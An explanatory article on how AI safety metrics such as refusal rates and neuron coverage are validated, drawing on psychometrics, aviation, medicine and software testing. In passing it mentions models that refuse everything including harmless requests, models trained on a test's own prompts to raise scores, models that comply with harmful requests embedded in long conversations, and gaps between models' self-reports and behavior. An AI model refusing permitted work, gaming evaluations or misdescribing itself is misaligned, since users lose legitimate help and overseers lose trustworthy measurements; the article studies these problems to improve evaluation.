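# How new AI safety metrics are validated against safety measures from aviation, medicine and software engineering

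## What makes a safety metric valid

An AI safety metric is a number that people use to judge how safe an AI system is, together with the procedure that produces it. Examples include the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses and the number of near-collisions that a self-driving car has per thousand miles. Developers publish such figures when they release a system, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) among the indicators for deciding which AI models carry systemic risk. Validating a metric means finding out whether it tracks the safety it is meant to measure. Aviation, medicine and software engineering have validated their own measures for decades. Most of the vocabulary of validation comes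 from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things nobody can see, such as anxiety or intelligence.

A language model that refuses 980 of 1,000 test requests for dangerous help may still be unsafe. Safety is a construct, a quality that a metric should capture but that nobody can observe directly, so it has to be inferred from something countable, such as the 98% refusal rate. That inference can go wrong in several ways. The test may leave out the requests that would do the most damage. The model may refuse a blunt request but comply when the same request comes in the middle of a long conversation. The 2% failure rate, which produced 20 bad answers in the test, would produce 20,000 if users sent a million such requests.

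*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five test sets into one score. Four of the five appear to measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94%, and nearly every model passed nearly every item, so a score of 98% on one of these sets hardly distinguishes one current model from another.

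HarmBench is a set of harmful requests with an average pass rate of 0.67. Stewart and colleagues took the responses of 81 models to 398 of its prompts, hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them from the rest. If the score reflected a single tendency to refuse, one number per model should have been enough, but using three cut the prediction error from 0.322 to 0.258. The three numbers covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training. After the researchers removed those items, two numbers still predicted the responses better than one, though by a smaller margin. The audit covers one release of one leaderboard, with two language models as judges, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.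 Still, a score of 98% on such a test can be an average of behaviors that do not rise and fall together across models.

### Repeatability and validity

If the developer runs the same 1,000 prompts the next day and gets 98% again, the metric has good repeatability, meaning that measuring the same thing again gives the same result. Psychologists call this "reliability", a word that engineers use for a system's freedom from failure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, from validity, which is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible.

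Reliability and validity can be seen as regions on one continuum. To check a model's refusal rate, for example, a developer could repeat the same prompts, reword them, use another team's prompts, pay people to spend an hour trying to coax harmful help out of the model, or read logs of its responses to real users. Agreement is harder to achieve at each step, but it is also stronger evidence that the metric is valid.

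Some repeatability is necessary all the same, because noise hides real relationships. The classical formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of A × repeatability of B).

If two metrics track exactly the same thing but have repeatabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, their correlation will be only about 0.63. Current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety.

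A perfectly repeatable score can also be worthless. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) repeats an earlier distinction about coaching. A test is working properly if coaching raises a pupil's score and also improves their schoolwork, but if coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of what it is meant to measure. A developer who trains a model on the test's own prompts is coaching it. The refusal rate may rise to 98% on every repetition, but the increase is meaningful only if the model's behavior outside the test has changed too.

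### The kinds of validity

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate about a test before selling it. Cronbach and Meehl were on the committee, and their paper explains the four kinds of validity it identified.

A test has content validity when its items are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. To establish it, the tester defines that full set and samples from it systematically. For a refusal rate, this means listing the harmful requests that matter, and roughly how important each one is, before writing any prompts.

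Predictive and concurrent validity are both judged by comparing a test with a criterion, the psychologists' term for an established measure or real outcome. Validity is predictive if the criterion is measured later, as when a model's refusal rate before release predicts its rate of harmful answers over the next three months. It is concurrent if both are measured at about the same time, as when an automated score agrees with the grades experts give the same conversations that week. In either case, what the test itself measures may be of no interest. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

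Construct validity is needed when no reference measure or universe of items is good enough to define the quality being measured. The investigator must then argue from many indirect findings. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence. Correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale would support that claim. Near-zero correlations with social class and career aims would support it just as much, because they would make it hard to argue that the test measures academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues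 note that nobody has yet drawn up an explicit nomological network for AI.

Campbell and Fiske later named the two kinds of evidence in the anxiety example. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is weak correlation with measures of other constructs. People tend to forget discriminant validity. A refusal score may agree with a second refusal score but also correlate with models' results on a mathematics exam, in which case general capability could explain both correlations. The score may also be high because a model refuses everything, including harmless requests.

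Such contamination can be roughly estimated, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. In Cronbach and Meehl's illustration, a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, so at least 16% of the test's repeatable variance is irrelevant. The same test correlates 0.60 with performance on creative problems in a laboratory, so tentatively at least 36% of that variance is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than simply calling the test valid.

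In 1955, construct validity was one of four kinds of validity. By the late 1980s it had absorbed the others, chiefly through the work of Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service. *Validity* (Messick, 1987) held that construct validity is the only type, and a 1989 handbook chapter developing this position became the standard statement of it. If a refusal test samples harmful requests well, or its scores forecast later incidents, each of those facts is evidence about what the score means, which is what construct validity concerns. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, never to the test itself. Messick named two threats to validity, both of which can affect the same refusal test. An assessment can be too narrow and miss parts of the construct, as a refusal test does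 if it contains only single messages. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as a model's familiarity with the wording of well-known test prompts.

Not everyone accepts the merger. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that a score that dependably predicts an outcome may be valid for that use even if nobody can say what construct it measures, and Salaudeen and colleagues largely agree. That might be enough for an insurer who only wants to predict next year's claims. But safety decisions usually concern a new system in new conditions, where a past correlation is of little help unless we know why it held. Cronbach and Meehl had noted the same problem for counselors, who must predict behavior in situations for which no correlation exists and so have to rely on the general construct.

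### The trait-and-method matrix

Any score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. To address this, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. The invented example below has two traits, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, and two methods, an automated prompt test and a session with human testers. The numbers are correlations across a group of models. Those in parentheses are repeatabilities, and those in bold are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait.

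| | Refusal, prompt test | Honesty, prompt test | Refusal, human testers | Honesty, human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, prompt test | (0.95) | | | |
| Honesty, prompt test | 0.70 | (0.93) | | |
| Refusal, human testers | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, human testers | 0.25 | **0.40** | 0.50 | (0.82) |

The bold figures should be clearly above zero, and at 0.45 and 0.40 they are, which is evidence of convergent validity. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, here 0.20 and 0.25, and they do. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this second requirement.

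The trouble is in the 0.70. Refusal on the prompt test agrees better with honesty on the prompt test than with refusal as human testers see it. A large part of both automated scores must come from the method, perhaps from how readily a model adapts to a test format. The gap between 0.70 and the 0.20 or 0.25 for the same pair of traits across methods gives a rough idea of how large. Someone who had only the automated scores, with their splendid repeatabilities, would never have noticed. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but that check needs at least three traits.)

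Real tables can look much worse. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reprinted, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at 0.13.

The matrix is now also used outside personality testing. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies it to ergonomic assessments of factory work, again requiring that traits affect the scores more than methods do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), researchers gave language models a new questionnaire about themselves and correlated the answers with those on a standard personality inventory. Both are self-reports, so agreement between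 them is closer to evidence of repeatability than of validity. In a harder check, the researchers compared the questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 responses that the models gave to behavioral prompts. They found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved, which suggests that a safety metric based on a model's self-reports may not reflect its behavior.

This analysis is hard to apply to ordinary AI benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that benchmark designers do not vary their methods systematically and often leave the concept they are measuring vague, so a full grid of traits and methods rarely exists.

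### From a score to a claim

Two recent frameworks carry this vocabulary into AI evaluation, and they start from opposite ends.

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim being made. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version of their framework for policymakers, reduces it to three questions: what is being claimed, what was tested, and does the test support the claim? The evidence needed depends largely on whether the claim concerns something directly measurable or a construct such as safety. If a developer claims only that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests of the kind in the test, the test measures what is claimed. It remains to check whether the prompts cover that kind of request and whether the result carries over to other settings. If the developer claims that the model will refuse about 98% of harmful requests from users next month, that is a different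 measurable quantity, so the main evidence has to be predictive. To claim that the model is safe, the developer needs to establish construct validity in full, with convergent and discriminant evidence and a theory of how the pieces fit together. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Weak evidence for the broad claim does not invalidate the narrow one, which makes the framework useful in practice because most people who use a benchmark did not design it and cannot change it.

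*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, using text that demeans social groups as its running example. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by the phrase. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that names particular groups and linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. The third is the measurement instruments, such as annotators with written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts. The fourth is the measurements themselves. Researchers systematize the concept, operationalize it as instruments, apply the instruments, and then interrogate the results using the kinds of validity described above, revising the definition if needed.

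Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without an explicit definition in between. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counted as a stereotype, and may have decided differently. An explicit definition also makes disagreement between instruments easier to diagnose. If two instruments implement the same definition and give different results, at least one is faulty. If they implement different definitions, the instruments or the definitions may be at fault, or there may be no fault because the two measure different things that share a name.

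### What the older fields count

Aviation divides the number of accidents and failures by exposure, the amount of opportunity for failure. Exposure is usually measured in flight hours, though some statistics use departures because much of the risk is during takeoff and landing. Engineers also use flight hours in design targets. For large passenger aircraft, the customary target is that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

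Medicine counts deaths, which leave little room for interpretation, and adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a patient during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it, so a drug trial compares the frequency of adverse events in treated patients with that in a control group. Exposure is the number of patients, or the number of patients multiplied by years of follow-up.

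For a program that runs continuously, such as a flight-control system, software engineers count failures per hour. For a program that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown system, they estimate the probability of failure per demand. A refusal rate resembles a per-demand figure, with each harmful request as a demand. But a per-demand figure predicts failures in service only if the test demands resemble those in service, in both kind and frequency, and few refusal tests use prompts chosen to meet that condition.

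In aviation, medicine and software engineering, the most serious event measured is itself a harm, such as a death, so no correlation with another measure is needed to show that it matters. A model's refusal of a test prompt matters only to the extent that it is connected to harms outside the test.

### Three ways to compare an AI metric with another field's

When AI researchers write that they have compared a metric with established practice, they may mean any of three things, which provide very different amounts of evidence.

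A validation study may correlate the new score with an outcome from the older field, for example by checking whether automated vehicles with more near-collisions also have more crashes. A near-collision is then a surrogate measure, an early or frequent event that stands in for a late or rare one. A strong correlation is direct evidence of predictive validity.

An AI safety metric may be modeled on a metric from another field. Neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that a set of tests activates, imitates code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Whatever evidence exists about the original metric does not validate the new one. Borrowed units have the same problem. Failures per flight hour is a useful rate partly because one hour of cruising is much like another, but a conversation with a casual user is not interchangeable with a conversation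 with a determined attacker.

Developers of an AI safety metric may instead have borrowed the procedure an older field uses to check its measures. Drug researchers have ways to test whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, predicts its effect on strokes, and the same test can apply to an AI model's scores before and after release. Wallach and colleagues say they want this kind of borrowing and are not suggesting that AI systems be given tests designed for humans. The method of checking transfers between fields, but an instrument that is valid in one context may fail in another, so each new use needs a new check.

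Correlation with an outcome is the most direct evidence that a metric is valid, and the kind AI has least of. It requires a trustworthy reference measure, but Desai and colleagues remark that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, so a new benchmark can only be checked against one that may itself be invalid. If the two disagree, we can't tell whether the new test, the old test or the idea behind both is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl describe psychologists who wanted to know whether a patient who counts the dots while copying a certain figure is "compulsively rigid", and who used psychiatrists' ratings as the criterion. Suppose a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid mainly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity, even though the psychiatrist's rating is the criterion.

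Comparing a safety metric with real-world outcomes would be a stronger test than comparing it with other benchmarks, but harms that follow a chatbot conversation mostly go unobserved, and the developer usually holds the conversation counts needed to calculate a rate of harm. Where nearly every model scores above 90%, the scores also vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Samples are small as well. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.69, and that calculation treats the models as independent even though many come from the same few developers.

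Desai and colleagues respond by giving up on any single trusted reference and comparing whole groups of benchmarks that share a label. Starting from flawed measures has good precedent. Cronbach and Meehl recount that the first criterion for temperature was how hot things felt. Mercury thermometers agreed only roughly with touch, but observers agreed with one another when reading them, and melting points that had seemed to vary turned out to be nearly constant. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed.

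## Neuron coverage and code coverage

Neuron coverage imitates code coverage, which programmers like because they can measure it before anything goes wrong. They cannot count undiscovered faults, and the failure rates of critical systems are often too low to measure by testing, but a tool can quickly report which parts of a program the tests did not run. Engineers who test neural networks for cars and medical devices wanted a similar metric.

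### What the two metrics count

Suppose a hospital program calculates a drug dose in ten lines, two of which run only when the patient is a child. Tests with only adult patients execute eight lines, which gives 80% statement coverage, and a coverage tool identifies the two untested lines. Branch coverage is stricter and measures how many of each decision's possible outcomes the tests have produced. Certification guidelines for the most critical flight software also call for evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

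Low code coverage is a bad sign because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never execute. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. A line that calculates a dose from a patient's weight may work for 70 kilograms and fail when the weight field is empty, yet one test with a 70-kilogram patient covers it. If the programmer forgot to write an allergy check, the coverage tool has no untested line to report.

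Code coverage reveals very little about a neural network, because every input goes through much the same arithmetic and a single test can execute nearly every line. What the network has learned lies in the connections between its neurons, simple units that each turn their inputs into one number, the activation. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that alters images until at least one of several similar networks gets them wrong. They proposed counting neurons instead of lines:

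neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input ÷ all neurons.

The tester has to choose the threshold *t*, and this choice strongly affects the coverage figure. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same input covers 4/6 of the neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 (17%) at 0.75. In the eight real networks in the study, the original test images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without its threshold, and no fact about the network makes one threshold the right one.

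Later researchers added variants. One divides the range of activations that each neuron showed in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts neurons that the tests push outside that range. These measures all treat a neuron or a piece of its range as the counterpart of a line of code, but the comparison is loose. A line that does not run has no effect on the result, whereas a neuron below the threshold still passes its activation on and can influence the prediction, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (a DNN, or deep neural network, is one with many layers).

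### Does code coverage predict faults?

Even if neuron coverage were closely analogous to code coverage, the analogy could make it only as credible as code coverage itself, for which the evidence is mixed. Early studies were fairly favorable. According to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), Wong and colleagues found that tests' ability to detect faults correlated more strongly with coverage than with the number of tests. Andrews and colleagues studied one industrial program with known faults and judged coverage a sensible and practical measure.

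Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes challenged the use of code coverage as a measure of how well tests catch faults in a 2014 study of large Java programs. A larger set of tests usually executes more code and also catches more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. They therefore compared test suites with the same number of tests. They measured fault detection with a mutation score, for which a tool plants small faults in a program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and counts how many of these "mutants" the tests catch. Later papers differ on how much of the correlation remained. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes it as low to moderate. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*,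 say that it can largely disappear.

The relationship between code coverage and real bugs depends on whether researchers compare test suites within one system or compare whole projects. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes work by Kochhar and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation between coverage and the effectiveness of tests in one large system and a strong one in another. Across whole projects, however, coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs that appeared after release, even relative to code size. Within one system, a suite that reaches more of the code has more chances to hit its bugs, but the difficulty of the task, the skill of the programmers and the number of users who report bugs probably matter more when projects are compared. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.17 between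 statement coverage and defects in 680 data points. Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects, and the result is statistically significant, but coverage accounts for only about 3% of the variation in defects (the square of −0.17 is 0.029).

The relationship between coverage and fault detection may also be strongly nonlinear. Chekam and colleagues found that the rate of fault detection rises significantly only once coverage is high. If that holds generally, a team that raises coverage from 30% to 60% gains little, and a single correlation over the whole range doesn't show that the benefit comes mainly at high coverage.

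Zhao and colleagues examined whether any of this applies to tests written by language models. They had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, giving each model both the buggy and the corrected version, and collected 101,123 tests. When the models worked from correct code to catch bugs that later changes might introduce, some kinds of coverage were useful for comparing different models' tests, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tests. When the models worked from buggy code to expose the existing bug, coverage was unreliable. A model that reads a faulty line may write a test that expects the faulty answer, so the test executes the line and raises coverage but passes without exposing the bug.

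### How software engineers judge a metric

In 1992 Norman Schneidewind, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, set out six criteria for validating a software metric against what he called a quality factor, an outcome such as the number of faults. The standard IEEE 1061, which the engineers' professional body first issued in the same year, uses almost the same list. Meneely, Smith and Williams, in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*, give definitions that reduce to these questions:

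| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Association | Do the metric and the number of faults have a strong linear correlation? |
| Consistency | Does ranking components by the metric put them in the same order as ranking them by faults? |
| Discriminative power | Does some cutoff value of the metric separate components with many faults from components with few? |
| Tracking | When a component's faults increase or decrease over time, does the metric change with them? |
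| Predictability | Does the metric forecast the number of faults with acceptable accuracy? |
| Repeatability | Do the relationships hold in several projects, or throughout the life of one? |

Schneidewind's "repeatability", which IEEE 1061 calls "reliability", requires a relationship to recur elsewhere, a harder test than getting the same reading twice. The tracking criterion is harder to meet than it looks. Meneely and colleagues remark that one could refute the claim that low coverage causes faults by showing that fixing a fault leaves coverage unchanged. It often does, because correcting one line does not change how many lines the tests execute.

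All six criteria compare the metric with an outcome. Barbara Kitchenham, Norman Fenton and others accepted the criteria but argued that they were not enough, because a metric can predict faults without measuring the property it is named after, and can measure that property well but predict faults poorly. Psychologists had the same argument about whether a test is valid if it predicts an outcome but is not tied to a construct.

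Meneely and colleagues screened 2,288 titles, kept 20 papers that proposed ways to validate software metrics, and extracted 47 distinct criteria, some of which contradict each other. For example, Fenton held that measures of a program's complexity must be additive, while Lionel Briand and colleagues held that they need not be. Elaine Weyuker held that a complexity measure should never rate a program as less complex than one of its parts (monotonicity), but Kitchenham and colleagues rejected this as a general requirement because it assumes a particular kind of scale. None of the 20 papers offered criteria sufficient to make a metric valid. Meneely and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to researchers' different purposes. Some want numbers that help a manager decide what to inspect, and will tolerate theoretical flaws if the decisions improve. Others want to understand software,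 and regard a metric with an incoherent definition as useless however well it correlates. Meneely and colleagues advise choosing criteria that show whether a metric is fit for its intended use, rather than whichever criteria it happens to pass.

Two of the 47 are especially relevant to coverage. Non-collinearity asks whether a metric still predicts faults after the analyst controls for confounding factors, of which the size of the program is the usual one. Large programs have more faults, and they also score higher on nearly every measure of complexity. Suppose, to invent an example, that complexity correlates 0.60 with faults and 0.80 with size, and that size correlates 0.70 with faults. The correlation between complexity and faults with size held constant is

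(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.09.

Size accounted for nearly all of the 0.60. Inozemtseva and Holmes applied the same idea to coverage, treating the number of tests as the confounding factor. It applies equally to safety scores that rise with a model's general capability. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) applies the check to its own metric, prompt coverage, which does not depend on the program under test. Prompt coverage predicted fault detection on two sets of programming tasks even after controlling for the number of tests. With three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the probability of detecting a fault by only 7 to 9 percentage points. With more tests, the gain vanished because the tests already caught most faults.

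A metric is non-exploitable if people cannot raise it without improving the thing it stands for. Lines of code is an exploitable measure of effort, for example, because programmers can write longer code. Code coverage is also easy to exploit, since a test that calls every function but never checks an answer can reach 100% and will detect only crashes. This does little harm while programmers use coverage to find code they forgot to test, but it becomes a problem when someone sets a target such as 90%.

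### Neuron coverage against robustness and defects

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran one of the first large checks of neuron coverage in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks to recognize handwritten digits or small color photographs. They then attacked each network with three methods that slightly alter an image so that the network misclassifies it, and retrained a copy on the altered images from each attack, which produced 75 more networks. For all 100 networks, they calculated 25 metrics, including eight kinds of coverage and two measures of robustness. The first robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an attacker must change an image before the network's answer can change. The second, the Lipschitz constant, is an upper bound on how strongly the output can react to a small change in the input.

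Neuron coverage had a correlation between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares orderings, so their test is closest to Schneidewind's consistency criterion, which neuron coverage failed. The only positive result for any kind of coverage was weak and appeared only on the photographs. Meneely and colleagues list a criterion that applies to such results, a priori validity, which requires researchers to state the expected relationship before looking for it, because anyone who tries enough metrics will eventually find a correlation by chance.

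In this first comparison, Dong and colleagues gave every network for a given dataset the same test images, so differences in coverage reflected differences between networks. This is a flaw, because code coverage describes a set of tests. Their second comparison was closer to how testers would use the metric. They added the altered images to the tests and compared the rise in coverage with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any kind of coverage except one, which was negatively correlated with the CLEVER score on the photographs. Neuron coverage therefore failed the tracking criterion as well.

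Most of the coverage metrics did correlate with one another, but this is weak evidence of validity because they are all computed from the same activations in similar ways. Their correlations with other metrics also varied between types of network, and one family, GoogLeNet, often showed the opposite pattern from the others. A metric whose correlations reverse between network designs does poorly on Schneidewind's repeatability criterion.

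Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites, over 200,000 images in all, with different levels of neuron coverage. They applied two standard attacks to sets of 100 images, adding a term to each attack that rewarded spreading activation more evenly across neurons, and varied the term's weight. The networks included six image classifiers and two that predict a car's steering angle. A suite's defect detection rate was the share of its altered images that the network got wrong.

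Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection for 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. It was negative in 33 combinations and positive in 23, two of them strongly, and the other eight had no value to report. They conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, and one of their figures fits this well. As the weight on spreading activation rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. But some loss of success is unsurprising when an attack must also spread activation, however useful coverage is. The correlations look more erratic than negative. At a threshold of 0.2, one attack gave −0.23 for a small network and 0.76 for a deeper network of the same type. The average over networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and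 threshold. The exception was −0.38, at the threshold of 0, where most neurons already counted as active.

The experiment is stronger evidence about whether neuron coverage can be exploited. The added term raised coverage at the 0.2 threshold by an average of 17% of its original value, but the attacks found fewer errors. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images, with a negative correlation in 44 of the 64 combinations. A tester who used coverage as a target could therefore raise the score and end up with worse tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against maximizing it.

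Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether coverage helps developers choose images for retraining. They repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues on four image datasets. They used a tool called DeepHunter to rotate, blur or otherwise alter training images. They kept the altered images that the network got wrong and that also raised coverage, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network at each stage. Coverage rose, but no measure of the network's quality improved steadily with it.

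To separate the effect of coverage from that of extra training, they then trained one set of networks on misclassified images that raised coverage and another on misclassified images that did not. The two sets showed no statistically significant difference on any of 11 measures of robustness, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Two of the p-values were 0.079, so a small benefit is possible, but a developer who ignored coverage would have lost little. Attacks that use the network's gradients, which show how its error responds to each pixel, also found significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter did. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports a similar result for networks that detect people in images: retraining made them more robust, but using coverage to guide the tests brought no significant further gain.

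After Yang and colleagues retrained networks to resist gradient attacks, accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. DeepHunter therefore exposes weaknesses that retraining against the stronger gradient attacks does not fix. It did so even when the researchers restricted it to the smooth kinds of pixel change those attacks use. Tools like DeepHunter may be worth running for that reason, although there is no evidence from the comparison of training images that DeepHunter's coverage score makes it useful.

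None of these studies directly tested discriminative power, by finding a cutoff that separates good networks from bad ones, or predictability, by forecasting failures in use. A useful cutoff seems unlikely. Yuan and colleagues note that, with an activation threshold of 0.2, the ordinary training images of a standard photograph dataset can activate every neuron in one common network. Any test suite that adds to those images then also scores 100%, however good or bad the added tests are.

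### Neural Coverage and its critics

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the problem was how researchers had defined coverage, and presented a replacement called Neural Coverage at a software engineering conference in 2023. They listed eight requirements for a coverage metric. It should describe a neuron's continuous output, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of outputs within each layer, and how densely outputs cluster. It should also be able to use information from the training data, run efficiently as matrix operations, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and need no settings such as a threshold.

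Neural Coverage first computes the variance of each neuron's output across the tests, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A neuron that gives nearly the same output for every test has a low variance. The metric then computes the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which measures how far their outputs vary together. The score of a layer with *m* neurons is the sum of the absolute values of these variances and covariances, divided by *m*². The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

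To check Neural Coverage, Yuan and colleagues used test suites that they could rank by diversity in advance. They took 100 images from a standard test set and added random noise to make two sets of altered copies, one as large as the full test set and one ten times as large. They argued that the full test set is the most diverse, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller. Most older metrics scored the larger set of copies highest, which suggests that they respond more to the number of images than to their variety. For one network, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.2 percentage points with the full test set and by 4.5 with the larger set of copies. Neural Coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order, with scores of 1.03, 0.47 and 0.05.

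Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that the new metric is not really a coverage metric because it is not monotonic, meaning that adding tests can lower its score. A coverage score should never fall when tests are added, since new tests cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 leaves the mean at 0 but lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score drops by more than a third, even though the larger suite contains every test in the smaller one and may be better. Ordinary neuron coverage is monotonic because a neuron that has once exceeded the threshold stays covered.

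Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. They argue that a variance that stays level or tends to fall is a sign that the tests have already explored nearly all of the neuron's behavior. Under this rule, the tests at +5 and −5 leave the score at 100.

The remedy makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests at +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and the tests at +10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. If the tests at +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and recalculated the score each time. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on a set of small photographs, and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Such a gap would make it hard to compare two similar test suites, but it is too small to overturn the results on the noisy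 copies, where the full set scored about twice as high as the next set in the closest case, and at least 14 times as high on ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that the score has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to judge what share of the job is done or when to stop. Yuan and colleagues reply that they did not try to define a maximum because nobody can yet eliminate a network's errors, and that developers should push the score as high as they can. A percentage can also give a false sense of completeness, since neuron coverage easily reaches 100%. The second objection is that the score, a sum over layers, is meant to reflect all of them but mostly reflects the last, which supplied more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined.

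How serious these defects are depends on the intended use, as Meneely and colleagues would expect. A team that wants to know whether a growing test suite has become more thorough needs a metric that is monotonic and gives stable scores. A tool that searches automatically for inputs that cause errors mostly needs a score to guide its search, and Neural Coverage did well at this. When Yuan and colleagues used various metrics to guide the alteration of photographs, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced with Neural Coverage, 4,730 of the 10,000 produced by random alteration, and 1,063 of the 1,817 produced with neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues accept that this experiment was properly designed and that, apart from the problem with monotonicity, the metric could be useful for guiding such searches.

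Kim and colleagues are much more critical of the evidence that Neural Coverage measures the quality of a test suite, because nobody has validated the ordering of test suites by diversity that served as the reference measure. Diversity has several meanings, and noisy copies of one photograph may look alike to a person but produce very different activations in the network. Kim and colleagues compared the pattern of activations from the full test set with the pattern from noisy copies of 100 images. The difference was tiny when they chose the 100 images at random, as Yuan and colleagues had done, and roughly 200 times larger when all 100 came from a single cluster of similar images.

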